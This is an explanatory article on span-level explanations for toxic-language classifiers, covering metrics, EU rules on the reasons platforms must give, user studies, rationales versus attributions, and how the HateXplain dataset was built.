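# Span-level explanations in toxic-language classifiers: what marked words reveal about bias and error

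## Toxicity labels and who needs reasons for them

Toxic-language classifiers are programs that sort online posts by how abusive they are. News sites and social media platforms use them because people post far more than any staff can read. A classifier usually gives a whole post one label or score. A span-level explanation also marks the words the label is based on, so a reader might see "toxic" with the word "idiot" highlighted.

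In this field, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. It covers insults, threats, profanity and hate speech. The wording comes from Perspective, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and much later research adopted it. Because the definition depends on how readers are likely to react, applying it is a matter of judgement, and people judge differently.

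### From a text to a decision

To build a classifier, developers collect posts, have people (annotators) label them, and train a model on the result. The model splits a new post into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. "You're an idiot" might get 0.93 and "I don't agree" 0.04. The platform chooses the score at which to act, and often sets two thresholds. For instance, software might delete posts above 0.95 at once and queue those between 0.70 and 0.95 for a moderator, who decides whether they stay up. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), an experiment with professional moderators, describes roughly this arrangement. Software immediately removes what it flags with high confidence, and trained reviewers handle everything else, including user reports and appeals against the software's decisions.

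Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) used more than 412 million comments to study how Facebook automatically enforces its rules on violence and incitement. The system either deleted a comment or hid it. It did so right after the comment appeared, before any person had looked at it.

### Toxic, offensive, hateful

The three terms overlap, and datasets use them inconsistently. Offensive language is the loosest term, covering wording that many readers find crude or insulting, whoever it is aimed at. Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) adopts the United Nations definition, which covers attacks on people "on the basis of who they are". This is wider than many legal definitions, which often require incitement to violence, but it excludes ordinary personal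 insults.

Three comments under a lasagne recipe can show how offensive language, toxicity and hate speech differ. "This damn recipe is wonderful" contains a swear word that may offend some readers, but it probably wouldn't make anyone leave the discussion. "You're an idiot if you can't follow this" is offensive and toxic, but it isn't hate speech because it insults people for their cooking, not for belonging to a particular group. "Catholics can't be trusted to follow a recipe" counts as hate speech because it disparages a religious group, even though it contains no rude words.

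That last case is hard for software to classify and hard to highlight. A swear word is easy to mark, but the sentence about Catholics is offensive because it combines a group name with a claim about the group, and no single word is offensive by itself.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose 100 comments arrive, annotators judge 20 of them toxic, and the classifier flags 16. Of those 16, 12 really are toxic. The other 4 are false positives, harmless comments that got a flag. The 8 toxic comments that slipped through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 12 of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches: 12 of 20, or 0.60. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean,

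$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67,$$

which drops sharply when either of them is low.

ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on a threshold. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. If the toxic comment has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give 0.50.

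Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. The same classifier might then flag 36 comments, including 18 of the 20 toxic ones, which raises recall to 0.90 and lowers precision to 0.50. The AUC does not change. The better setting depends on whether the platform would rather fail the author of a harmless comment by flagging it or the target of an insult by missing it.

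These figures also carry over poorly from a test set to a live site. At the original threshold, the classifier wrongly flags 4 of 80 harmless comments. On a forum where only 20 comments in 1,000 are toxic, it would still catch 12 of the toxic ones, but it would also flag about 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Precision would be 12 out of 61, about 0.20, so about four in five flags would be mistaken despite the classifier's respectable AUC. This is one reason why people who work with flags want more than a score.

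### Who uses what at the end of 2026

*Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) analysed 439 million notices that eight very large platforms had filed about their moderation decisions in the EU, and found that software carried out the vast majority of those decisions. The notices can't be used to count toxicity classifiers, though, because they cover all sorts of rule-breaking and the software may be anything from a word filter to a neural network.

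Perspective long served sites that could not build their own classifier. According to OODA Loop, YouTube and Facebook were already developing in-house classifiers when the service appeared in 2017. The New York Times adopted it that year to open more articles to comments, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for migration, because AI has moved on and demand for a standalone tool has shrunk. The closure also affects the many researchers who used Perspective's scores to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from it for how the field measures toxicity.

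It is being replaced in part by large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. An operator gives the model a written policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. To change the rule, the operator edits the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need newly labelled posts. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the forum-software company Discourse points users of its old Perspective plug-in to a feature of this kind, which each community can adapt to its own character. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models as a second check on some content before enforcing its rules.

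A language model can also write out a reason. Liartis and colleagues built a research system that looks up words in a vocabulary of derogatory terms (3,904 entries for English), asks a language model whether the post uses the term offensively, and has the model explain its answer in a sentence or two. A second branch looks for posts that attack groups without relying on such terms. In a human evaluation, the combined system did better than a language model alone. However, a fluent explanation may not reflect what caused the verdict, and the same is true of highlighted words.

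### Three people looking at the same flag

Imagine that a classifier gives "My gay neighbour makes a killer lasagne" a score of 0.81, and the comment disappears.

Someone whose comment has been removed wants to know why and how to get it restored. A useful answer includes the rule, the part of the comment that supposedly broke it, a way to appeal, and a notice if software made the decision. "We removed this under our rule on threats because of the word 'killer'" explains a bad decision well, since the commenter can see the mistake and dispute it. "Your comment violated our community standards" gives them nothing specific to dispute.

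A moderator who sees a comment in the queue or on appeal has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to trust the flag. A short explanation that she can check against the post helps, ideally one that looks wrong when the classifier is wrong. A highlight on "killer" or "gay" would work. *Explainability and Hate Speech* reports that highlights with a stated reason made experienced moderators somewhat faster.

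This one comment is less useful to the developer, who wants to know what the model has learned. For that he needs many posts, to see which words raise scores across thousands of them and whether the score falls when "tall" replaces "gay" in otherwise identical sentences (identity terms are a known source of false positives). He also needs the highlighted words to be the ones the model actually used. A reason that justifies the removal under the rules can serve a user well even if the classifier reached its score another way, but it would be worse than no reason for a developer looking for a fault.

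### What the law gives the user

Of these three people, only the user has a right to reasons under EU law. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) obliges hosting services, social media platforms included, to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" to anyone whose content they restrict because they consider it illegal or contrary to their own terms. Demoting a post counts, as does suspending an account. There are exceptions, chiefly for deceptive bulk advertising and for users whose contact details the service does not have. The statement must contain at least

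- what the service did to the content or account and, where relevant, in which territory and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether automated means played a part, in finding the content or in deciding about it;
- the law or the contractual term on which the service relies, with an explanation of why the content falls under it;
- the ways to object: the platform's own complaint system, an out-of-court dispute body, the courts.

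All this has to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. Article 17 does not require a platform to mark words, but marking a word and naming the rule it broke would be a natural way to state "facts and circumstances" about a long comment, and much more specific than naming the rule alone. If the user complains to the platform, Article 20 of the Act forbids it to settle the complaint solely by automated means, so a person then has to look at the post and judge the flag.

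The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. A little over 1,800 disputes went to outside bodies, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, and users won 52% of those resolved. These figures don't measure the error rate of moderation, because people appeal the decisions they think they can overturn and the totals include every kind of content. They do show that contesting a decision often works, which gives the quality of the stated reason some practical importance. That reason will nearly always concern a platform's own terms. Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge* cites a Commission figure that 99% of decisions in the first half of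 2025 enforced those terms rather than removing content reported as illegal.

Writers on explainable moderation often cite another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The 2021 paper that introduced HateXplain, a dataset of posts with the offending words marked, gives the GDPR's "right to explanation" as a reason to build interpretable models. Whether the GDPR contains such a right has been disputed since before it took effect in 2018.

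Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, specific legislation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 rather than in the article itself. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. For this reason, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation creates no right to have an individual decision explained. Others, including Selbst and Powles, pointed to Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In their view, information is hardly meaningful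 if it does not help a person contest the decision.

In February 2025 the EU's highest court took a position much closer to the second reading. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judgment in case C-203/22 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that shows which of his personal data the firm used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

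The Court based this on Article 15(1)(h), the right of access, so there is now a real right to an explanation, but only for the automated decisions that the GDPR covers. Deleting a remark about lasagne probably does not affect anyone "significantly" enough to qualify, though closing an account from which someone earns a living might. A removal that a moderator has genuinely reviewed is not covered, because it is not solely automated. For everyday moderation, the duty to give reasons therefore comes mostly from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, and the HateXplain paper claims too much when it appeals to the GDPR. The Court's remark about different data does apply well to text, where a platform would tell a user that the comment would have stayed up without the word "killer".

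These GDPR provisions are still in force in December 2026, although a reform is under way. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would have rewritten Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states had dropped that change, according to a later EDRi piece, *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

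### How users take an explanation

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities and many remove posts without explanation. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. About 37% did not understand why their post had been removed, and only 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. About 40% said they had received an explanation, and those users were more likely to call the removal fair (a regression coefficient of 0.384, after controls for age, education, gender and history on Reddit). They were also slightly more inclined to post again (0.088). Among users who had received an explanation, the only feature of it associated with perceived fairness was that it told them something new. Whether it came from a person or a bot made no detectable difference.

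A survey like this cannot establish whether explanations cause the feeling of fairness, since communities that explain their decisions may be better run in other ways. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) tested for a causal effect with an experiment. They showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal the removal of someone else's comment. They varied whether the comment was hate speech or merely profane, whether a human or an algorithm had removed it, and whether the notice gave no reason, a link to the community guidelines or a specific reason. The link lowered trust and made the outcome seem less fair. Participants also rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human moderator, especially when neither gave a reason, which the researchers had not expected. The participants were bystanders, so people who have just lost their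 own post may react differently. Even so, the result is evidence against the most common shortcut, which is to refer people to the rules.

Other studies measure what users do after a removal rather than how they feel about it. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found lower odds of further removals among users who had received an explanation. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined which explanations work, using 11.8 million moderation notices from 2021 to 2025. The researchers counted users as compliant if they neither largely stopped posting nor kept having posts removed. Compliance was highest after notices from bots. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.045 higher than after notices from individual moderators and 0.078 higher than after notices from anonymous team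 accounts.

Their finding on length matters more for anyone designing an explanation. Longer and more elaborate notices were associated with more repeat violations, and the link was much steeper for harmful or illegal content (a slope of 0.90) than for account problems such as a profile that is too new (0.19). Notices that gave a cause were associated with fewer violations. This would favour a brief notice that still gives a reason, such as a marked word beside the name of a rule. But none of these studies compared notices with and without marked words, and moderators may simply write more to the people who behave worst. Harmful or illegal content also made up only about 131,000 of the 11.8 million notices, and most users in the data never had a second post removed, so the differences in repeat violations come from a small minority.

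## Three things a highlighted span can mean

Suppose a moderator opens the comment "My gay neighbour is an idiot" and finds "idiot" highlighted. The highlight could be a rationale, a toxic span or an attribution. All three look the same on screen, so she can't conclude anything from the highlight until she knows which one it is.

A rationale is the set of words a person marks as the reason for the label they gave. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had annotators label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then highlight the words that could justify a hateful or offensive label.

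A toxic span consists of the words that make a post toxic. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) took posts that earlier raters had found toxic and asked annotators to highlight whatever in each post fitted the usual definition of toxicity.

An attribution is a score that measures how much a token contributed to a classifier's output. Software computes a score for each token and colours the tokens with the highest scores.

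Rationales and toxic spans often, but not always, cover the same words. A rationale for labeling "Catholics are idiots" as hate speech needs to include "Catholics", because without the group it is an ordinary insult. Someone looking only for the rude part may mark just "idiots". A harmless post has no toxic span, but it can have a rationale for the label "harmless". Small differences in the instructions also affect what people mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets with explanations and found that researchers variously told annotators to mark words "justifying", "constituting" or "indicating" a label.

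Rationales and toxic spans describe the text and its readers. People can mark them before a classifier exists, and retraining the classifier doesn't change them. An attribution describes one model, and retraining may change it completely. There are therefore two standards for judging highlights. Plausibility is how closely a highlight matches what a person would mark, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier relied on. As Wiegreffe and Marasović point out, researchers can use human highlights to measure plausibility but not faithfulness.

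### From marked film reviews to models that mark their own

The first rationales in this kind of research were for film reviews. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted classifiers to learn more from each labelled example. One of them highlighted the passages in 1,800 reviews that recommended seeing the film or avoiding it, about eight or nine per review.

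They then made copies of each review with one highlighted passage deleted. A classifier should be less sure about the copy, since some of the evidence has gone. For a positive review they wrote this as

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu,$$

where $x$ represents the words of the full review, $v$ those of the shortened copy, $w$ the weights that the classifier gives to words, and $\mu$ the smallest acceptable drop in its score. The training procedure could violate the rule at a cost. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, while marking passages roughly doubled the annotation time for most annotators.

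The researchers did not treat these highlights as a description of the classifier, writing that rationales "need not correspond to machine learning features". They found that the unmarked parts of the reviews also helped the classifier learn. In a separate test of agreement, two annotators highlighted some of the same words in support of opposite labels. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A rationale therefore shows which words a particular reader thought supported a particular label.

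Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did without human highlights in training. Their model has two parts. A generator reads the whole text and selects some words, and an encoder, which receives only those words, predicts the rating. Training keeps this cost low:

$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

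Here $x$ is the text, $y$ its true rating, and $z$ a row of ones and zeros for selected and unselected words. The first term is the prediction error, the second counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected words. Six neighbouring words in the middle of a review add $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ to the loss, but six scattered ones add $6\lambda_1 + 12\lambda_2$, so training favours short phrases. On beer reviews, 96% of the words that the model selected to predict the rating for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 38% for a simpler linear classifier.

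Lei and colleagues also called the selected words a rationale, although no person had given them as a reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to the term because it covers several concepts and implies human intent. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of four current language models, also uses "rationale" for the explanation each model writes alongside its label.

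### Two classifiers, one correct flag

Two imaginary classifiers show the difference between describing a text and describing a model. Each starts from a score of 0.05, adds a fixed amount for certain words, and flags any comment that scores above 0.70. Both receive the comment "My gay neighbour is an idiot".

| | Starting value | "gay" | "idiot" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
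| Classifier B | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Both classifiers are right to flag the comment, because it insults someone. Annotators mark "idiot" whether the researcher wants a rationale or a toxic span. Their marks do not depend on the classifier, so a researcher cannot detect the problem with B from the label and the marks together.

The attributions differ between A and B. In a model this simple, a word's attribution is just the amount it adds. The word that annotators marked accounts for 0.80 of the 0.82 added in A, or 98%, but only 0.10 of the 0.82 added in B, or 12%. Nearly all the rest in B comes from "gay".

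B's fault causes mistakes on other comments. "My neighbour is an idiot" scores 0.85 with A but only 0.15 with B, so B misses the insult. If both classifiers also add 0.04 for "killer", then "My gay neighbour makes a killer lasagne" scores 0.11 with A and 0.81 with B, so B flags a compliment. A developer could find the fault by testing enough comments like these, or by comparing B's attributions with human marks on a single comment that B got right.

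The comparison can miss a problem with B, though. For "Gay people are idiots", annotators explaining a hate speech label would mark the group as well as the insult, so all of B's 0.82 would fall on marked words and B would look sound. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, note that relying on group names is often not a mistake, given how researchers usually set up the task. The test works best on posts where the identity term is incidental.

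It also needs a real attribution, and it fails if the highlight only imitates the ones people make. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that wrongly classifies this film review as negative because of the word "Iran": "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the result. But the model highlights "disappointed", because its developers trained the part that selects words to copy human highlights. If B were trained the same way, it would highlight "idiot", as the annotators did, and still flag people for the word "gay".

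Real classifiers do not simply add up a score for each word, so software has to estimate how much each word contributed, and the estimates can be wrong. Still, Mathew and colleagues show a hateful post that several models labelled correctly, each with a different set of important words.

### Six hard cases

The three kinds of highlight tend to cover the same words in ordinary insults, but they differ in the comments below. We assume that the reader in the rationale column chose the right label and that the classifier in the last column reacts mainly to single words.

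| Case | Comment | Rationale | Toxic span | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted insult | "He called the chef an idiot" | Harmless: "He called" | None | "idiot" |
| Counter-speech | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" | Harmless: "stop calling" | None | "disgusting", perhaps "immigrants" |
| Negation | "No immigrant deserves to die" | Harmless: "No" | None | "deserves to die" |
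| Reclaimed slur | "Happy birthday to my favourite queer", from a gay friend | Harmless: "Happy birthday", "my favourite" | None | "queer" |
| Sarcasm | "Well done, genius, you burnt the water" | Toxic: the whole comment | "genius", or none if annotators disagree | Very little, since "Well done" looks friendly |
| No hostile word | "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture" | Toxic: "these Portlanders", "ruining the culture" | None | Whatever raised the score, perhaps "ruining" |

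In the quotation, the counter-speech (a reply that opposes hateful talk) and the negation, other words cancel the insult. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that highlighting cannot justify a "no attack" label, because nobody can highlight the absence of offensive content. That is true of "I made lasagne", but annotators could mark "No" and "stop calling". The toxic-language datasets described so far lack such marks, because Mathew and colleagues collected no highlights for normal posts and Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked only for toxic words. An attribution that allows negative values can help show whether a classifier uses the cancelling words. If "No" lowers the classifier's score substantially, the classifier has taken some account of the negation, while an attribution value near zero suggests that it has not.

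Classifiers do get these cases wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests specific abilities with 3,728 short cases. Perspective correctly classified only 3.8% of the negated statements and 15.6% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that language models also did poorly on these tests, with average error rates on quoted counter-speech of 77% for Mistral, 85% for Flan-T5 and 94% for Llama-3. All three are open models that are now well behind the best.

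In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) matched hateful or false statements with replies that contested them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so a highlight on those words would look the same in both. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies in the hate speech pairs hateful. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly labelled 15.8% of replies hateful or false when it had failed to identify that they only mentioned the harmful words, compared with 4.5% when it had identified this.

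Quotation marks can confuse people too. One comment in the data of Pavlopoulos and colleagues doubted whether "people are dumb" was the best description, and raters judged it toxic. Later annotators did not agree on any toxic words in it, yet the researchers' best span-finding program marked some. The program had learned from annotators' marks, so its highlight was a prediction of the toxic span and not an attribution either.

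With a reclaimed slur, the text may not contain the fact that decides whether it is toxic. "Happy birthday to my favourite queer" is affectionate from a gay friend and possibly an insult from a hostile colleague. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined how people judge such tweets when they assume that the author does or does not belong to the group. In a model of their decisions, group membership was the feature used most often, though its importance varied by slur. Perspective gives the tweet the same score either way. Even knowing who wrote it may not be enough, since members of a group can also disparage one another, as the definitions in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) make clear. An annotator can consider all this when choosing a label, but the text has no word to mark for it.

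Sarcasm and the complaint about Portlanders present the opposite problem, a toxic comment with no toxic words. The Portlanders complaint is a real comment from the dataset of Pavlopoulos and colleagues. Its gold span (the annotators' combined marks) is empty, as it is for nearly half the posts in the dataset, partly because annotators disagreed. Pavlopoulos and colleagues explain that a sarcastic post implying that people from some place are inferior may have a toxic message that cannot be traced to particular words. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests because whether a joke is hateful depends so much on the reader's values.

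A comment with an empty toxic span may therefore be harmless, like "No immigrant deserves to die", or hostile, like the Portlanders comment. Attributions are almost never empty, because some tokens contribute more than others to any score. Software that explains a flag on the Portlanders comment might highlight "ruining", and a moderator could easily mistake that for the offensive word.

### Typed spans and written implications

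Typed spans, which give each marked phrase a role, recover some of what plain spans miss. In "Immigrants are parasites", Calabrese and colleagues mark "Immigrants" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison but no protected characteristic, so it is rude but doesn't break a hate speech rule.

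A post breaks the rule only if every required role has some words attached to it and no words express disagreement. In "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty", the disagreement is marked separately, so the post stays up. Plain toxic spans have no label for disagreement. The highlights that made professional moderators faster in *Explainability and Hate Speech* were labelled by role.

The format takes more work per post, its roles suit one particular policy, and it still depends on finding words to mark. In a post objecting to a woman breastfeeding nearby, Calabrese and colleagues mark "can do it at home" as the negative opinion, though the phrase looks innocuous by itself. When a model fills in the roles, fixed rules turn them into a verdict, so a reader can see exactly how the verdict follows from the roles, but not why the model assigned a role to those words.

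Free-text explanations don't have to use the post's own words. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) devised a form in which annotators judge whether a post is offensive, whether its author meant to offend, whether it is lewd and whether it targets a group. If it does, they name the group and write out the stereotype the post implies. For "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied statement is that women are less qualified. For the Portlanders comment, an annotator might write "people from Portland spoil the places they move to". Annotators also record whether the author seems to belong to the group, which at least gives them somewhere to note a suspected reclaimed slur. Sap and colleagues collected these forms for 44,671 posts.

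*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) extended written implications to explain harmless posts as well, with notes such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate", which a highlight could not express.

Unlike a highlighted span, a sentence describing what a post implies doesn't show where in the post the problem lies. The sentence is also an interpretation, which the person who wrote the post may reject. Two annotators can word the same stereotype so differently that it is hard to score a model's version. Sap and colleagues' early models were reasonably good at deciding whether a post was biased (F1 of about 0.80) but poor at writing out the implication.

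A wrong written explanation can also make people's judgments less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had 454 people judge 30 posts, some with explanations and some without. On subtly toxic posts, explanations written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for explanations from GPT-3.5, only 60% of which were correct. GPT-3.5's explanation of one subtly toxic post wrongly described it as harmless. Of the participants who read that explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

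## HateXplain: hate speech posts with the words annotators relied on

Many experiments with rationales for hate speech use HateXplain, an English dataset. Mathew and colleagues built it from 20,148 posts, of which 9,055 came from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network that promotes free speech and has attracted users banned from Twitter. Three paid workers read each post, labelled it as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named the group it targeted. If most of them found it hateful or offensive, two or three people then marked the words that could justify the label.

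### Choosing the posts

Hate speech is a small share of what people post, so a random sample of this size would have contained little of it. Mathew and colleagues therefore merged three existing lists of words associated with abuse and searched for posts that used them. The tweets come from a 1% random sample of Twitter between January 2019 and June 2020. The Gab posts come from an earlier project, *Spread of hate speech in online social media*, for which Mathew, Dutt and colleagues (2018) downloaded 21 million posts from October 2016 to June 2018.

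The Gab project also supplied one of the three word lists. The researchers took candidates from Hatebase, a database of hateful terms, and from Urban Dictionary, then dropped any that were ambiguous on Gab. Hatebase includes "banana" and "bubble", for example, which mostly appear in harmless posts. They kept 45 words and two-word phrases, and found at least one in 167,782 posts, or 0.79% of the collection. They warned that such a list misses people who spread hate through images and videos.

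Mathew and colleagues excluded posts with links, pictures or videos from HateXplain because annotators might not have been able to see what the posts referred to. This excluded a large share of Gab posts, since about 46% of those in the original collection had some kind of attachment. They also removed reposts and duplicates and replaced usernames with a placeholder, but kept emojis, which can change the meaning of a post.

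### Labels, targets and marks

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To apply, they needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%. In a trial, 621 of them labelled 20 posts each, and the researchers kept the 253 who classified posts accurately. The instructions warned about the content, defined each label and gave worked examples. The majority of the three votes decided the final label:

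| | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal | Undecided | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 708 | 2,328 | 5,770 | 249 | 9,055 |
| Gab | 5,227 | 3,152 | 2,044 | 670 | 11,093 |
| Both sites | 5,935 | 5,480 | 7,814 | 919 | 20,148 |

A post is undecided if the three workers each chose a different label. Two of them must then have thought it at least offensive, so all 919 undecided posts would have had a majority for toxic if the only options had been toxic and harmless. Mathew and colleagues excluded these posts from their experiments and divided the rest into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1.

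Gab supplied 88% of the hate speech and Twitter 74% of the normal posts, and the posts from the two sites come from periods that don't overlap. A classifier could therefore gain some accuracy by recognising Gab's style or the news of 2017, which would not help it on another site.

The researchers counted a group as a post's target if at least two of the three workers had named it. Black people, Muslims and Jews were the most frequent targets of hate speech, while offensive posts most often targeted women, Black people and gay people.

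Annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per post in both hateful and offensive posts, or roughly a quarter of the dataset's average post length of 23.4 tokens. That is longer than a single slur and is usually enough to include the targeted group or part of the claim about it.

The marked words may not show why each annotator voted as they did. The abstract of the HateXplain paper describes them as the parts of the post on which annotators based their decisions. But according to the paper's account of the procedure, after the vote, people marked words that could justify the final label. A worker who had voted "offensive" might therefore have marked words in support of "hate speech". The researchers tried to return each post to the workers who had labelled it, but according to a footnote, this was not always possible. A rationale in HateXplain is therefore somewhat looser than the usual definition.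 It shows which words someone thought could support the majority's label, though that person may have preferred another label or never voted on the post.

### From several people's marks to one target

The published files keep each annotator's answers separately. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* includes a Gab post complaining about Black trainee doctors, which two annotators called hate speech and one called offensive. The files store each annotator's marks as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every marked token.

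To train a classifier on these marks, researchers need to combine the rows. The classifiers that Mathew and colleagues trained in this way contain an attention mechanism, which gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The human marks have to take the same form before anyone can compare the two. The researchers first average the rows, so that a word marked by two people out of three gets 2/3. They then apply a function called softmax:

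$$t_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the average for token $i$, $t_i$ is its share of the final target, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that controls how sharply the target favours marked words. Suppose three people mark the offensive comment "They are lazy idiots", and one of them leaves out "lazy":

| | "They" | "are" | "lazy" | "idiots" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
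| Ana's marks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's marks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla's marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Target at temperature 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Target at temperature 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are 1, 1, 1.95 and 2.72, which add up to 6.67. Dividing each by the total gives the shares in the table. "They" gets 0.15 although nobody marked it, because $e^0$ is 1. At a temperature of 0.2, dividing the averages by the temperature gives 0, 0, 3.33 and 5, and their exponentials are 1, 1, 28 and 148. Nearly all the weight falls on the two marked words, and "idiots" gets about five times as much as "lazy".

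The temperature matters more in longer posts. If three people all mark the same 5 tokens in a post of 23, the 18 unmarked tokens together receive 57% of the weight at a temperature of 1, but only about 2% at 0.2. Mathew and colleagues chose the temperature by testing values on the validation set, so the gap between marked and unmarked words in the target reflects what suited the classifier and doesn't measure how strongly the annotators felt.

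Other researchers combine the marks differently. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022) compared the average with a strict rule that keeps only words everyone marked ("idiots") and a lenient one that keeps words anyone marked ("lazy idiots"). Accuracy was 0.700 with the strict rule, 0.689 with the average and 0.680 with the lenient rule, differences too small to show which is best. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority marks, the lenient rule and graded weights, which preserve some of the disagreement.

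A rule can also be stricter for some posts than for others. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, keep a word if at least half of the people who marked the post chose it. This is a majority vote when three people marked the post, but when only two did, a single mark is enough, as under the lenient rule. Two papers that both score highlights against "the HateXplain rationales" may therefore use different gold spans for the same post.

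### What the word lists leave out

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, explains that searching by keyword is appealing because slurs and profanity are common in hate speech. But people also express hatred through stereotypes, sarcasm, irony, humour and metaphor, and a keyword search finds such posts only if they also contain a listed word. The complaint about Portlanders ruining the culture would probably never have entered HateXplain. Other datasets also lean towards explicit abuse. *Latent Hatred* (2021), which introduced a dataset of implicit hate speech, reports that all but one of the public datasets it compared had a concentration of profanity near or above 20% in the hateful class.

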